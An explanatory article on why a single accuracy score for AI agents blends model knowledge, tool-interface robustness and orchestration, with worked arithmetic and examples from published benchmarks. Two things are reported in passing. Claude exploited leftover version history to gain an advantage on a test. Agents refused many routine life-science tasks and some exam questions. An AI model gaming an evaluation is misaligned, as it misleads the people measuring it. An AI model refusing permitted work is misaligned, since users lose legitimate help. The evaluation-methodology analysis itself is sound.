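# Why a single accuracy score for AI agents mixes model knowledge, tool-interface robustness and orchestration

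## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that gives it tools and manages its steps. A model on its own only produces text. It cannot look up today's exchange rate, run a program or change a file, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives these limits as the reason for connecting models to search engines, databases and code interpreters. The connecting software is the harness, often called a "scaffold". It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, handles errors and decides when the run ends. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, likewise says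 that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness working together.

Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions and tasks, or items. A grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the agent passed each item. The share of items that the agent passed is its aggregate accuracy, and leaderboards usually print that one number next to the name of the model. Several quite different things feed into it:

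- **Model knowledge** is what the model knows and can work out without acting on anything outside itself.
- **The tool interface** consists of the names, descriptions, argument formats, returned data and error messages through which a model uses a tool. Tool-interface robustness is how well success survives changes and faults in that interface.
- **Orchestration** means deciding which steps to take, in what order, what to remember, when to retry and when to stop.

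### One task from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark item asks for the 2024 revenue of a company's Danish branch in US dollars, and a database lists the figure in thousands of kroner. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex goes through, and the same cycle applies to answering this item.

The harness first builds the context, meaning all the text the model will see: general instructions, a list of the available tools with their arguments, and the question. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a database query. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The model requests an exchange rate, converts the number and submits the result. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool request, and the grader then compares the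 submitted figure with the correct one. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is the transcript.

Something can go wrong at every step:

| Step | Model knowledge | Tool interface | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness builds the context | (the model has not run yet) | The tool's description omits that amounts are in thousands | The harness leaves out an instruction about which exchange rate to use |
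| Model chooses a tool and writes the arguments | The model confuses revenue with profit | The model writes `year` where the tool requires `fiscal_year` | The model guesses the figure from memory and never queries |
| Tool runs | (the model is waiting) | The harness fails to recognise the request, so nothing runs | The harness gives up after a timeout without retrying |
| Result returns | (the model is waiting) | The output arrives cut off before the row that matters | The harness deletes an earlier result to save space |
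| Model reads the result and continues or stops | The model multiplies by the rate when it should divide | An error message does not name the faulty argument | The model stops at the kroner figure, or repeats one query until its steps run out |
| Model submits | The model misjudges how many digits are meaningful | The submission form rejects a comma in the number | The right figure appears in the closing message, but the model never submits it |

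Every cell is scored as a fail. The faults in the interface column occur in practice, though they may look trivial. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a family of open models with tools presented in several formats, and reports that it was hard to make each format expose everything the model needed. In some runs the model sent `date_of_birth` to a tool that required `dob`, which caused validation errors and retries. These errors are not evidence that the model didn't know what a date of birth was.

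Developers may also be able to fix an agent's errors without changing the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths, which start from the current folder, after it had moved out of the project's root folder. Anthropic's engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the model then used it without error.

### Interface robustness belongs to a pair

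Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied what happens when a tool call is lost. Before a model's output is scored, a parser extracts the tool calls from its text. If the parser does not recognise the format, it reports no call and no error, and the run looks exactly like one in which the model declined to act.

Wang and Sang tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight coding model, on BFCL, a benchmark of function calling. With the configuration documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the model scored 0.00 on a set of simple Python calls. They then replaced the adapter (the template that formats the prompt and the parser that reads the reply) and kept the weights, items and decoding settings the same. The score rose to 0.96. They also ran a different extraction program on the replies that had scored 0.00, and 92 of 100 passed the official checker.

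The template and the parser each followed their own specification, but the specifications disagreed. Over 200 items, replacing either one alone recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196. The original parser worked well with Qwen3, a model family whose format it matches. On a separate coding test, it found calls in 97 of 100 first replies from the 8-billion-parameter version. So neither a model's robustness to its tool interface nor the quality of an interface can be judged without specifying both the model and the interface.

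A total loss of this kind is probably rarer among the leading commercial models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, note that those models send structured tool calls through their vendors' interfaces, while harnesses for many smaller models have to extract the calls from ordinary text. With those harnesses, a run may fail because a strict parser rejects a misplaced comma that a lenient one would accept.

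Leading models still differ in which tool interfaces suit them. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built one harness at Amazon for seven model families and had to accommodate differences between them. GPT models work best when they edit code through a particular patch command. Grok-4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools for the same tasks. Line numbers in a displayed file help most models but hinder Grok.

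Tool names alone can affect an agent's score. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulated household in which an agent acts through 13 tools such as `Go` and `Take`. It renames the tools (`Go` becomes `NavigateTo`) and, in a further version, merges them into five. A call in the old style then returns "Invalid tool format", even though it expresses the same operation. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) assumes that the best name for a tool depends on the model. It gives a model the tool's description, has it propose a name many times, and adopts the name its proposals cluster around.

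A better interface also helps some models more than others. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark about operating particle physics software, gave 42 deployed models five requests each in two versions, one requiring the software's native syntax and the other a structured interface. The models passed 21 of 210 requests with the native syntax and 159 of 210 with the structured interface. The very small Gemma 3 270M passed none in either version, though its average partial score rose with the structured interface. This model had little ability for a better interface to bring out.

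Some failures fit more than one category. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B programming problems and one tool, `run_tests`. On 23 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function that the problem had asked it to write. This is a model error, and richer tool descriptions did not fix it. But when they switched on a setting that prevents calls to unlisted tools, wrong calls fell from 22 to 0 and passes rose from 44 to 61. One could reasonably attribute those lost points to either the model, which made the wrong calls, or the interface, which allowed them.

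### Who does the orchestrating

Either the model or the harness may handle orchestration. Anthropic distinguishes "workflows", in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model directs its own steps. For the Danish branch, a programmer could hard-code the sequence of query, convert and submit, and leave the model only the wording of the query. Or the programmer could give the model the tools and let it work out the order. In its developer documentation, OpenAI asks customers to choose a product partly by whether they want orchestration to run in a harness that OpenAI manages or in their own application.

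The model and the harness usually share the work. Even when the model picks every step, the harness controls what it remembers. A long run may overflow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Bolin explains that Codex then replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. If another harness's summary kept the revenue figure but lost the words "in thousands", the model would submit an answer a thousand times too small, and in the transcript this would look like bad arithmetic. More generally, Zhu and colleagues point out that a model able to finish a long task when the harness retrieves old notes may fail when the harness drops the oldest text.

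The harness includes more than orchestration. Guo and colleagues divide it into six parts: what the model observes, how its context is assembled, the control loop, the means of action, stored state, and verification. Observation and action make up most of the tool interface, and the other four parts mainly serve orchestration. This division is approximate because one function often depends on several parts. Perception, for instance, depends on both what a tool returns and what the context manager passes on.

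### Failures that belong to none of the three

An agent may do everything right and still fail, or do something wrong and pass.

Faults in the test environment may lower an agent's score. Zhu and colleagues cite BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that agents answer by searching the live web. When other researchers froze a copy of the pages, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Environment faults can also raise a score. Anthropic caught its model Claude gaining an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Limits that designers set deliberately also affect scores. When Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, pass rates rose by roughly 5 to 10 per cent.

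The grader may be wrong, as when one that expected "96.124991…" rejected "96.12".

An agent can also fail a task because a request is refused. The model may decline the request, or a safety filter at the company that serves the model may block it first. Zhu and colleagues report that one provider may filter a prompt that another runs. Unless the evaluator checks for such blocks, they count as failures of the model's ability.

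Chance also affects the score. A model's output varies between runs, so an agent may pass an item once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. Evaluators therefore run several attempts and choose how to score them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes 75 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, while the probability that it passes at least one of the three is over 98 per cent.

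### Knowledge-heavy and tool-heavy items

Which of these failures is likely depends on the benchmark item. Anthropic's tests for web search included questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as "who founded Apple?", and questions that need a search, such as the weather. The Apple question depends mostly on the model's knowledge, so a faulty harness is unlikely to cause a wrong answer.

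*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), by contrast, has tool-heavy items, where most of the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps. In one, the agent must find the best of several saved versions of a model. In the transcript, it identifies the version with the highest accuracy, 0.712, and notices that three of the individual tests produced errors. It then opens the test scripts one by one and finds that one of them expects a file where the agent had supplied a folder.

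Even so, the agent had to know enough Python to see why the script returned an error. Many items mix knowledge and tool use in this way. The Danish branch item, for example, requires both a working query and an understanding of what revenue is. An item's classification can also depend on the model. A model that had memorised the branch's published accounts could answer without querying the database, which would turn a tool-heavy item into a test of recall.

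### Three readings of one score

Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together, so an observed difference could come from either. Zhu and colleagues compare agent testing to wind tunnel testing. Engineers wouldn't compare two wing shapes by mounting them on different aircraft and flying them in different weather, but benchmark scores often come from different models in different harnesses.

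Scores can be confounded even when models run in the same harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of an Anthropic engineer's experience, describes a newer model that seemed to beat its predecessor. The newer model tended to add `LIMIT` clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The anecdote is second-hand and gives no figures, but it illustrates how a faulty harness can inflate the effect of a difference between models that would matter little in a sound one.

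Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. They observe that people interpret the same published score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of a deployable agent. They consider only the last interpretation well defined.

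Treating the score B(M, H) as a property of the model M ignores the effect of the harness H. Testing every model in one harness removes part of the problem, but the resulting ranking may not hold in another. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the ranking often changed with the harness.

Comparing scores over time has the same weakness. Anthropic writes that language models went from 40 per cent to over 80 per cent in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Models certainly improved, but the harness almost never stays constant between published scores, so the rise does not measure how much they improved.

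A company deciding whether to use an agent doesn't need to separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's, since it will get both together. The score describes the model at a particular reasoning-effort setting, in a particular harness, on a particular set of items. It can still mislead if the grader is faulty or the deployed version differs from the one tested. It also doesn't show what to fix. *Same Biology, Different Scores* describes this problem in biology benchmarks, where a failed item doesn't reveal whether the model lacked the biology knowledge or could not execute the code. The distinction matters because missing knowledge calls for better training, while failed execution calls for better tools.

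## The arithmetic of a mixed benchmark

Call the share of knowledge-heavy items in a benchmark w. If an agent passes a fraction K of the knowledge-heavy items and a fraction T of the tool-heavy ones, its aggregate accuracy A is a weighted average:

A = w × K + (1 − w) × T

With equal numbers of each kind, w is 0.5. An agent could then reach 70 per cent with K and T both at 0.70, with K at 0.80 and T at 0.60, or with K at 1.00 and T at 0.40. Readers cannot work out K and T from a leaderboard that prints only A.

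T is itself a blend. As a first approximation, picture a tool-heavy item as three hurdles. Let k be the probability that the model knows enough for the item, i the probability that its requests and their results pass through the tool interface intact, and o the probability that the orchestration brings the steps to a proper finish. If the agent must clear all three, and clearing one has no bearing on the others, then

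T = k × i × o

Suppose too that knowledge-heavy items need only knowledge, and that the model has enough of it equally often on both kinds of item. Then K = k, and the whole score becomes

A = k × [w + (1 − w) × i × o]

The score now depends on three unknowns. A score of 70 per cent on a half-and-half benchmark is consistent with any k from 0.70 to 1.00. If k is 0.70, tools and orchestration cause no failures. If k is 1.00, they cause the agent to fail 60 per cent of the tool-heavy items.

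### Three systems with one score

The systems below are invented, and all three score 70 per cent when half the items are of each kind.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (k) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Interface (i) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Orchestration (o) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on knowledge-heavy items | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy on tool-heavy items | 60% | 60% | 70% |
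| **Aggregate, half of each kind** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| Aggregate after a perfect interface replaces the old one | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Aggregate with 80% knowledge-heavy items | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Aggregate with 20% knowledge-heavy items | 64% | 64% | 70% |

Reporting the two item types separately distinguishes system 3 from the others. Its model knows less, but the system loses no accuracy when it has to use tools. Systems 1 and 2 still look identical, with K = 80 and T = 60. Dividing T by K gives the product i × o, which is 0.75 for both. The two scores don't show how much of that loss comes from the interface and how much from orchestration.

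A developer who doesn't know this could spend time fixing the wrong component. A perfect interface would raise system 1's score to 80 per cent. The same effort on system 2 would gain nothing, because its tools already work and its losses come from badly organised steps.

The three-way tie also depends on the mix. For systems 1 and 2 the formula reduces to A = 0.60 + 0.20w, while system 3 scores 0.70 at every w, so all three tie only at w = 0.5. Without any change to the systems, the first two lead by up to ten points when more of the items are knowledge-heavy and trail by up to ten when fewer are. The mix also determines how much a fault lowers the score. Repairing system 1's interface raises its score by 16 points on a benchmark with 20 per cent knowledge-heavy items, but by only 4 points on one with 80 per cent.

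An evaluator needs the score split by item type because the ranking can depend on the mix of items. But the split alone can't distinguish system 1 from system 2. That requires changing the interface or the orchestration and measuring how the score changes.

### Where the product breaks down

The product k × i × o helps show the problem, but real agents differ from it in several ways, some of which make the ambiguity worse.

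Knowledge failures and interface failures are not independent. In system 1, the model knows enough for 80 per cent of the tool-heavy items (k), and the interface works on 75 per cent (i). If the two kinds of failure occur independently, the agent passes 60 per cent of these items. If they never occur on the same item, it passes only 55 per cent. If the interface also fails on every item the model doesn't know enough for, the agent passes 75 per cent. The same k and i therefore allow any tool-heavy accuracy from 55 to 75 per cent.

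In practice, knowledge and interface failures probably overlap more than they would by chance, since hard tasks tend to require both more knowledge and more tool calls. An evaluator who divides T by K would then overestimate the interface's reliability. If system 1 passed 70 per cent of its tool-heavy items because of such overlap, the division would give 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88, for an interface that works only 75 per cent of the time.

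The product becomes exact, whatever the overlap, if i is the interface's success rate on only the items where the model knows enough, and o is the orchestration's success rate on only the items where the model knows enough and the interface holds. But i then no longer measures the interface alone. A better model knows enough for a different set of items, so i can change when a developer swaps the model and leaves every tool unchanged. Wang and Sang encountered the same dependence when one parser worked for Qwen3 but lost every call from Qwen2.5-Coder.

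Model knowledge can also determine whether an interface fault matters. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) contains 203 life-science tasks built from real datasets, some with planted traps. In one of these, the agent has to find the stretches of a genome that carry a particular chemical mark. The analysis software's default setting suits marks that sit in narrow peaks, but this mark spreads over broad regions. With that setting, the software runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but understates the marked area. An agent can change the setting if its model has knowledge of how the mark is distributed. Otherwise it is likely to submit the wrong answer, and its transcript will show no tool error.

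The same benchmark also makes it hard to treat knowledge as a single pass-or-fail requirement. Huang and colleagues found that agents that recognised a limitation in the data did not always account for it in their later analysis or conclusions. In such a run the model has the knowledge at one step but does not use it at another, which could fairly be called a failure of reasoning or of orchestration.

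There is also no single k that carries over from the knowledge-heavy items to the tool-heavy ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran leading models on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 per cent on the reasoning half, but they scored 58 and 50 per cent respectively on the knowledge half. Whether the two models should count as equal in k on a tool-heavy task depends on how much the task relies on recall, so it can't be determined from their averages over HLE-Diamond.

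The product also treats every failure as final, while a real agent often gets an error message and tries again. Suppose each of system 1's tool-heavy items needs one call, which fails a quarter of the time, and the harness now allows one retry with an independent chance of success. The call then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25², or about 94 per cent, and accuracy on tool-heavy items rises from 60 to 75 per cent. The interface is as faulty as before, and the gain comes from the retry rule, which belongs to orchestration, even though the example had already put orchestration at a perfect 1.00.

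Long tasks have the opposite effect. If each call has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that the agent cannot recover from, the agent gets through one call 98 per cent of the time, twenty calls 67 per cent and fifty calls 36 per cent. A single value of i for a whole benchmark is therefore an average over tasks of different lengths, and it would fall if the designers added longer ones.

How well an agent can recover from errors depends partly on the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares transcripts from several harnesses. The coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex let an agent go back and correct itself any number of times. Terminus-2, a harness made to run models from any company, holds the agent to a straight sequence of planning, executing and completing, which left agents more vulnerable to failure on tasks that need repeated refinement. The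 evaluator's software may also recover from some failures. Artificial Analysis retries a failed connection to a model up to 30 times, and its staff review any question that fails every time. This is sensible for measuring the model, but a customer whose system gives up after one failed connection will see worse results.

### The same arithmetic in a published index

Artificial Analysis also publishes the Intelligence Index, one of the best-known composite scores. Version 5 appeared in October 2026 and combines nine evaluations. The firm groups them by subject into four categories, each worth 25 per cent of the score: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Grouping them by whether the model has tools gives a different breakdown.

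| Evaluation | Content | Items | Tools | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall | 3,000 | No | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | No | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | No | 5% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | Yes | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 70 | Yes | 15% |
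| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | Yes | 10% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | Yes | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Multi-week business projects | 91 | Yes | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business applications | 657 | Yes | 5% |

The evaluations without tools carry 30 per cent of the weight but contain 4,100 of the 5,156 items. If every item counted equally, as in plain aggregate accuracy, their weight would be 80 per cent. One task in Terminal-Bench-Science currently counts for as much as 43 questions in AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis has good reason to keep 3,000 recall questions from outweighing 70 research tasks, but its weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and a different judgement would be just as compatible with the data.

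The index also combines different kinds of score, so a value of 58 does not mean 58 per cent of any single quantity. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons, which the firm converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective an agent completes, but no credit if the agent breaks a rule along the way.

Whether a model has tools is only a rough guide to what makes an item hard. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels each benchmark with the skills it involves, and both Terminal-Bench versions in the index have the label "reasoning" as well as "tool use". The original CritPt, a physics benchmark, had the reasoning label but no tool label. In version 2 the firm gives models a sandbox in which to run Python, so CritPt now counts as agentic too. Classing it as knowledge-heavy, on the view that its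 difficulty still lies mainly in the physics, would raise w from 30 to 40 per cent. GDP.pdf presents the opposite problem, because the model has no tools but the answers are in the documents it receives.

Giving an agent tools can lower its score on knowledge-heavy items, which the formula K = k does not allow for. Shi and colleagues made several question-answering benchmarks agentic by letting agents search, write files and run programs. Google's Gemini models relied heavily on search and often dropped a correct first idea after finding conflicting information online.

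Two of the published components happen to match the invented example almost exactly. On HLE-Diamond, without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 and GPT-6 Astra scored 64. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with tools, they scored 59 and 63, respectively. Both models ran at maximum reasoning effort.

| Weight on HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| 50% | 63.5 | 63.5 |
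| 20% | 60.8 | 63.2 |

Changing the weights can also reorder models on the full index. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Five per cent of the index rewards a model for not guessing when it does not know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly, and Opus on 50 per cent. Carbon therefore earned 0.05 × 89, or 4.45 points, from this component, and Opus earned 2.50. Without the component, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100 per cent, Opus would lead by about 58.4 to 57.4.

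The published totals are rounded, so Carbon's true lead could have been anything up to two points. The component supplied 1.95 of them, which means the order would reverse in nearly every case. One twentieth of the weight decided first place. (Newer models have since overtaken both: by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.)

Revisions of the index have already produced larger shifts. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported scores of 53 for both Argon and GPT-6 Astra, and 52 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Four weeks later, under version 5 and at the same effort settings, Argon scored 50, Astra 57 and Sol 55. The firm had changed both the components and their weights, so the totals alone do not show how much each change contributed.

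Even with fixed weights, the method of averaging can change the ranking. DISCERN scores agents at three levels: checking data, verifying analyses and forming hypotheses. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which, unlike an ordinary average, penalises uneven scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.1, 78.9 and 70.0 on the three levels, and Claude Opus 5 scored 85.3, 81.7 and 63.0. Sol led overall by 75.8 to 75.6, but an ordinary average would put Opus ahead by 76.7 to 76.3. Choosing between the two methods requires a judgement, separate from the scores, about whether strong data checking can make up for weak hypotheses.

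A benchmark's mix may matter less than it seems. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks and found that a single shared factor explained most of the variation in scores. A model that did better on one benchmark usually did better on many. If abilities rise together, changing the mix will seldom put a weak model above a strong one.

But their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and general ability is bound to dominate across so wide a range. Among leading models a point or two apart, the mix can still decide the order. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index appeared, six models each led at least one of its nine components. There is a similar case in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite from the research group Epoch AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra beat Claude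 Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lost on the software engineering version, 164 to 167.

Breaking a composite score into its parts helps locate a weakness. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, lists category scores next to each model's Intelligence Index total. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Science is its weakest category, but both science evaluations require the model to work through a computer environment, so the low score does not necessarily mean that it is poor at science. Raschka cautions that one cannot tell from a difference in score which design choice caused it.

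Component scores can locate a drop in an overall score, but explaining the drop may require reading the agents' responses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on a separate index for coding agents, with both models in the Codex harness. The component scores showed that most of the loss came from a 14-point fall on one benchmark, in which agents answer questions about software. The explanation came from the responses, which left out key facts more often than the older model's had.

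## Experiments that give the same questions with and without tools

Scoring knowledge-heavy and tool-heavy items separately has a weakness, because the two groups cover different subject matter. A model that knows enough for 80 per cent of one group may know enough for far more or far less of the other. Evaluators can avoid this by giving each item in two versions, called a matched pair, which should differ only in whether they need tools.

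For the Danish branch item, the tool version would stay as it is, with a database to query and an exchange rate to look up. The other version would print the relevant database row and the rate in the question. An agent that passes only the printed version can do the conversion, so it fails somewhere in the querying. An agent that fails both probably misunderstands the question. The two versions are still not perfectly matched, because with the row printed, the model doesn't have to recognise which row it needs, and that also takes knowledge.

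### Tasks that require code

*Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, applies this design to biology. It introduces DISSECT, a benchmark of nine tasks in biosecurity, the field that works to prevent harm from biological agents. Two of its subjects, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning, each come in two versions that test the same scientific content, but one version requires the model to write and run code. The researchers gave both versions to several frontier models.

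Some models scored near the ceiling without code and near the floor with it. In the earlier notation, k was close to 1 for these models and i × o was close to 0. Anyone who saw only the code version would have concluded that they knew almost no biology. The ranking of the models could also flip between versions, changing which model looked best at biology. On tasks that rely heavily on reasoning, code tools sometimes made results worse.

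The study is very small, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary. With only two pairs, an awkward file format or unclear instruction in one of them would affect half of the comparison. The results show that a model can lose nearly its whole score when a task requires code, but not how often this happens or how large the usual loss would be.

It is also unclear how much of the collapse comes from an inability to run code. Some models refused a task when they had a tool interface but answered it without the tools. A near-floor score may therefore reflect both tasks a model could not do and tasks it refused.

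### Refusals as a separate outcome

Refusals can be frequent enough to largely determine an agent's score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 107 life-science tasks, three times each. The benchmark has 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional requests that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the Routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the Red-Team tasks. An agent that refuses 74 per cent of the Routine tasks can't score above 26 per cent on them, whatever its model's knowledge of biology.

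In many of these cases, the serving company's safety filter blocked the request before the model could reason about it. Wintermute and colleagues identified these blocks by searching each transcript for the message or code that the filter returns. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4 per cent. The 4 per cent figure may understate the model's caution, because the model could not decline requests that the filter had already blocked.

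All of these tasks ran in an agent harness, so the results can't confirm that tools make refusals more likely. Testing that would require pairs of tasks in which only the tools differ. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses a similar design for a different question. It gives 19 models groups of three biological prompts that share a framing and differ only in the biological target and its risk classification. If a model refuses one prompt and answers another from the same group, the framing cannot be the reason.

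Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items without tools. With tools, it refuses 25 items and passes 60 of the other 75, which is also 80 per cent. The 20-point fall in its overall score could therefore come from the refusals rather than from poor tool use. The evaluator should still compare the two conditions on those same 75 items, because the refused ones may have been easier or harder than the rest.

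### Tools that the model may ignore

DISSECT's code versions require the model to use tools, whereas many other benchmarks make tools optional. A model that cannot run code will fail a task that requires it. If tools are optional, the model could ignore them and answer as it would without them, so a model with perfect judgement would never score lower for having them. The score with optional tools therefore depends partly on how well the model decides when to use them.

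Developers test models both with and without tools on the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the larger set from which HLE-Diamond derives. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's evaluation, gives both scores for Claude Mythos Preview. For the later Claude Fable 5, the two scores come from different sources. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* repeats the no-tools score from Anthropic's table, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* repeats the with-tools score from a table OpenAI published.

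| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 63.8% | +4.8 points |

The second difference is less reliable than the first, since the two companies may not have used the same settings.

A model's score with tools is hard to interpret without its score on the same questions when it has no tools. In the OpenAI table that noze repeats, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent. Those two scores alone don't show whether Fable 5.1 knows more or uses its tools better.

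Even when both scores are available, the gain from tools could have several causes. In the Mythos Preview test, "with tools" meant web search, fetching pages, running code and calling tools from within code. The harness also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which let a run continue for up to 3 million. The model might have gained by looking up a fact it didn't know, calculating something exactly, or working on a question for longer. It might also have found the exam's answers online, in which case the gain would not be evidence of its ability.

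Anthropic tried to exclude that last possibility by blocking websites known to discuss the exam and having another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check every transcript for answers taken from such sources. It counted confirmed cases as wrong, even if the model would have answered correctly on its own. This penalty lowers the score with tools, while any undetected lookups raise it, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 7.9 points.

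Refusals could also distort the gain from tools. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the exam's questions in independent testing, which is more than either difference in the table. Across the benchmarks in those tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions in its place, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. An evaluator who treated refusals differently with and without tools could therefore create or hide a gain.

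Adding one tool at a time would help to identify the source of a gain. A calculator can't supply a missing fact, and a search engine is a poor substitute for a calculator. The distinction matters because models can be good with one tool and bad with another. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested open-weight models on five benchmarks and found that Qwen2.5-72B did very well at answering factual questions through web search but poorly at solving mathematics problems with Python. A single "with tools" score would average over that difference. (Researchers can also give the model the missing fact directly, which a later section covers.)

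### Items gained and items lost

Comparing two percentages hides what happened to individual items. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 items without tools and 80 with them. Tools might have changed nothing. Or the results might look like this:

| | Passed with tools | Failed with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed without tools** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Failed without tools** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
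| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Here the agent got 15 items right only with tools and 15 others right only without them. The net change is zero, but preventing the 15 losses while keeping the gains would raise the score to 95. Evaluators should therefore publish all four inner cells of this table.

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, the same questions with and without tools. Both agents answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. For the runs without tools, they prompted each agent to write no code and reason only in text. The percentages below cover only the questions on which each agent called a tool when it could.

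| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both conditions | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Wrong in both conditions | 29.0% | 20.3% |

DeepEyesV2's outcome differed on nearly a fifth of the items, but the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled, leaving a net change of −0.1 points. The balance between gains and losses also varied by subject. On reasoning problems, Thyme gained 22.0 per cent of items and lost 3.3 per cent, although it called a tool on only 123 of these problems.

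Guo and colleagues also report that 93.2 per cent of the items DeepEyesV2 solved with tools could be solved without them. But they counted an item as solvable without tools if either the agent without tools or a separately trained text-only model got it right, which allows two attempts. The table above leaves out the text-only model and the items without a tool call, and there the figure is about 85 per cent (52.3 out of 61.6). The overlap is still large, but the tools look somewhat more useful.

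Chance can also produce a table like the first one. Suppose tools make no difference, and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing any item on any attempt. On average, two independent runs over 100 items would both pass 64 and both fail 4, with 16 passed only in the first run and 16 only in the second. These counts are close to the first table's 65, 5, 15 and 15. To rule out chance, an evaluator has to run each condition more than once and check whether outcomes differ more between conditions than between runs of the same condition.

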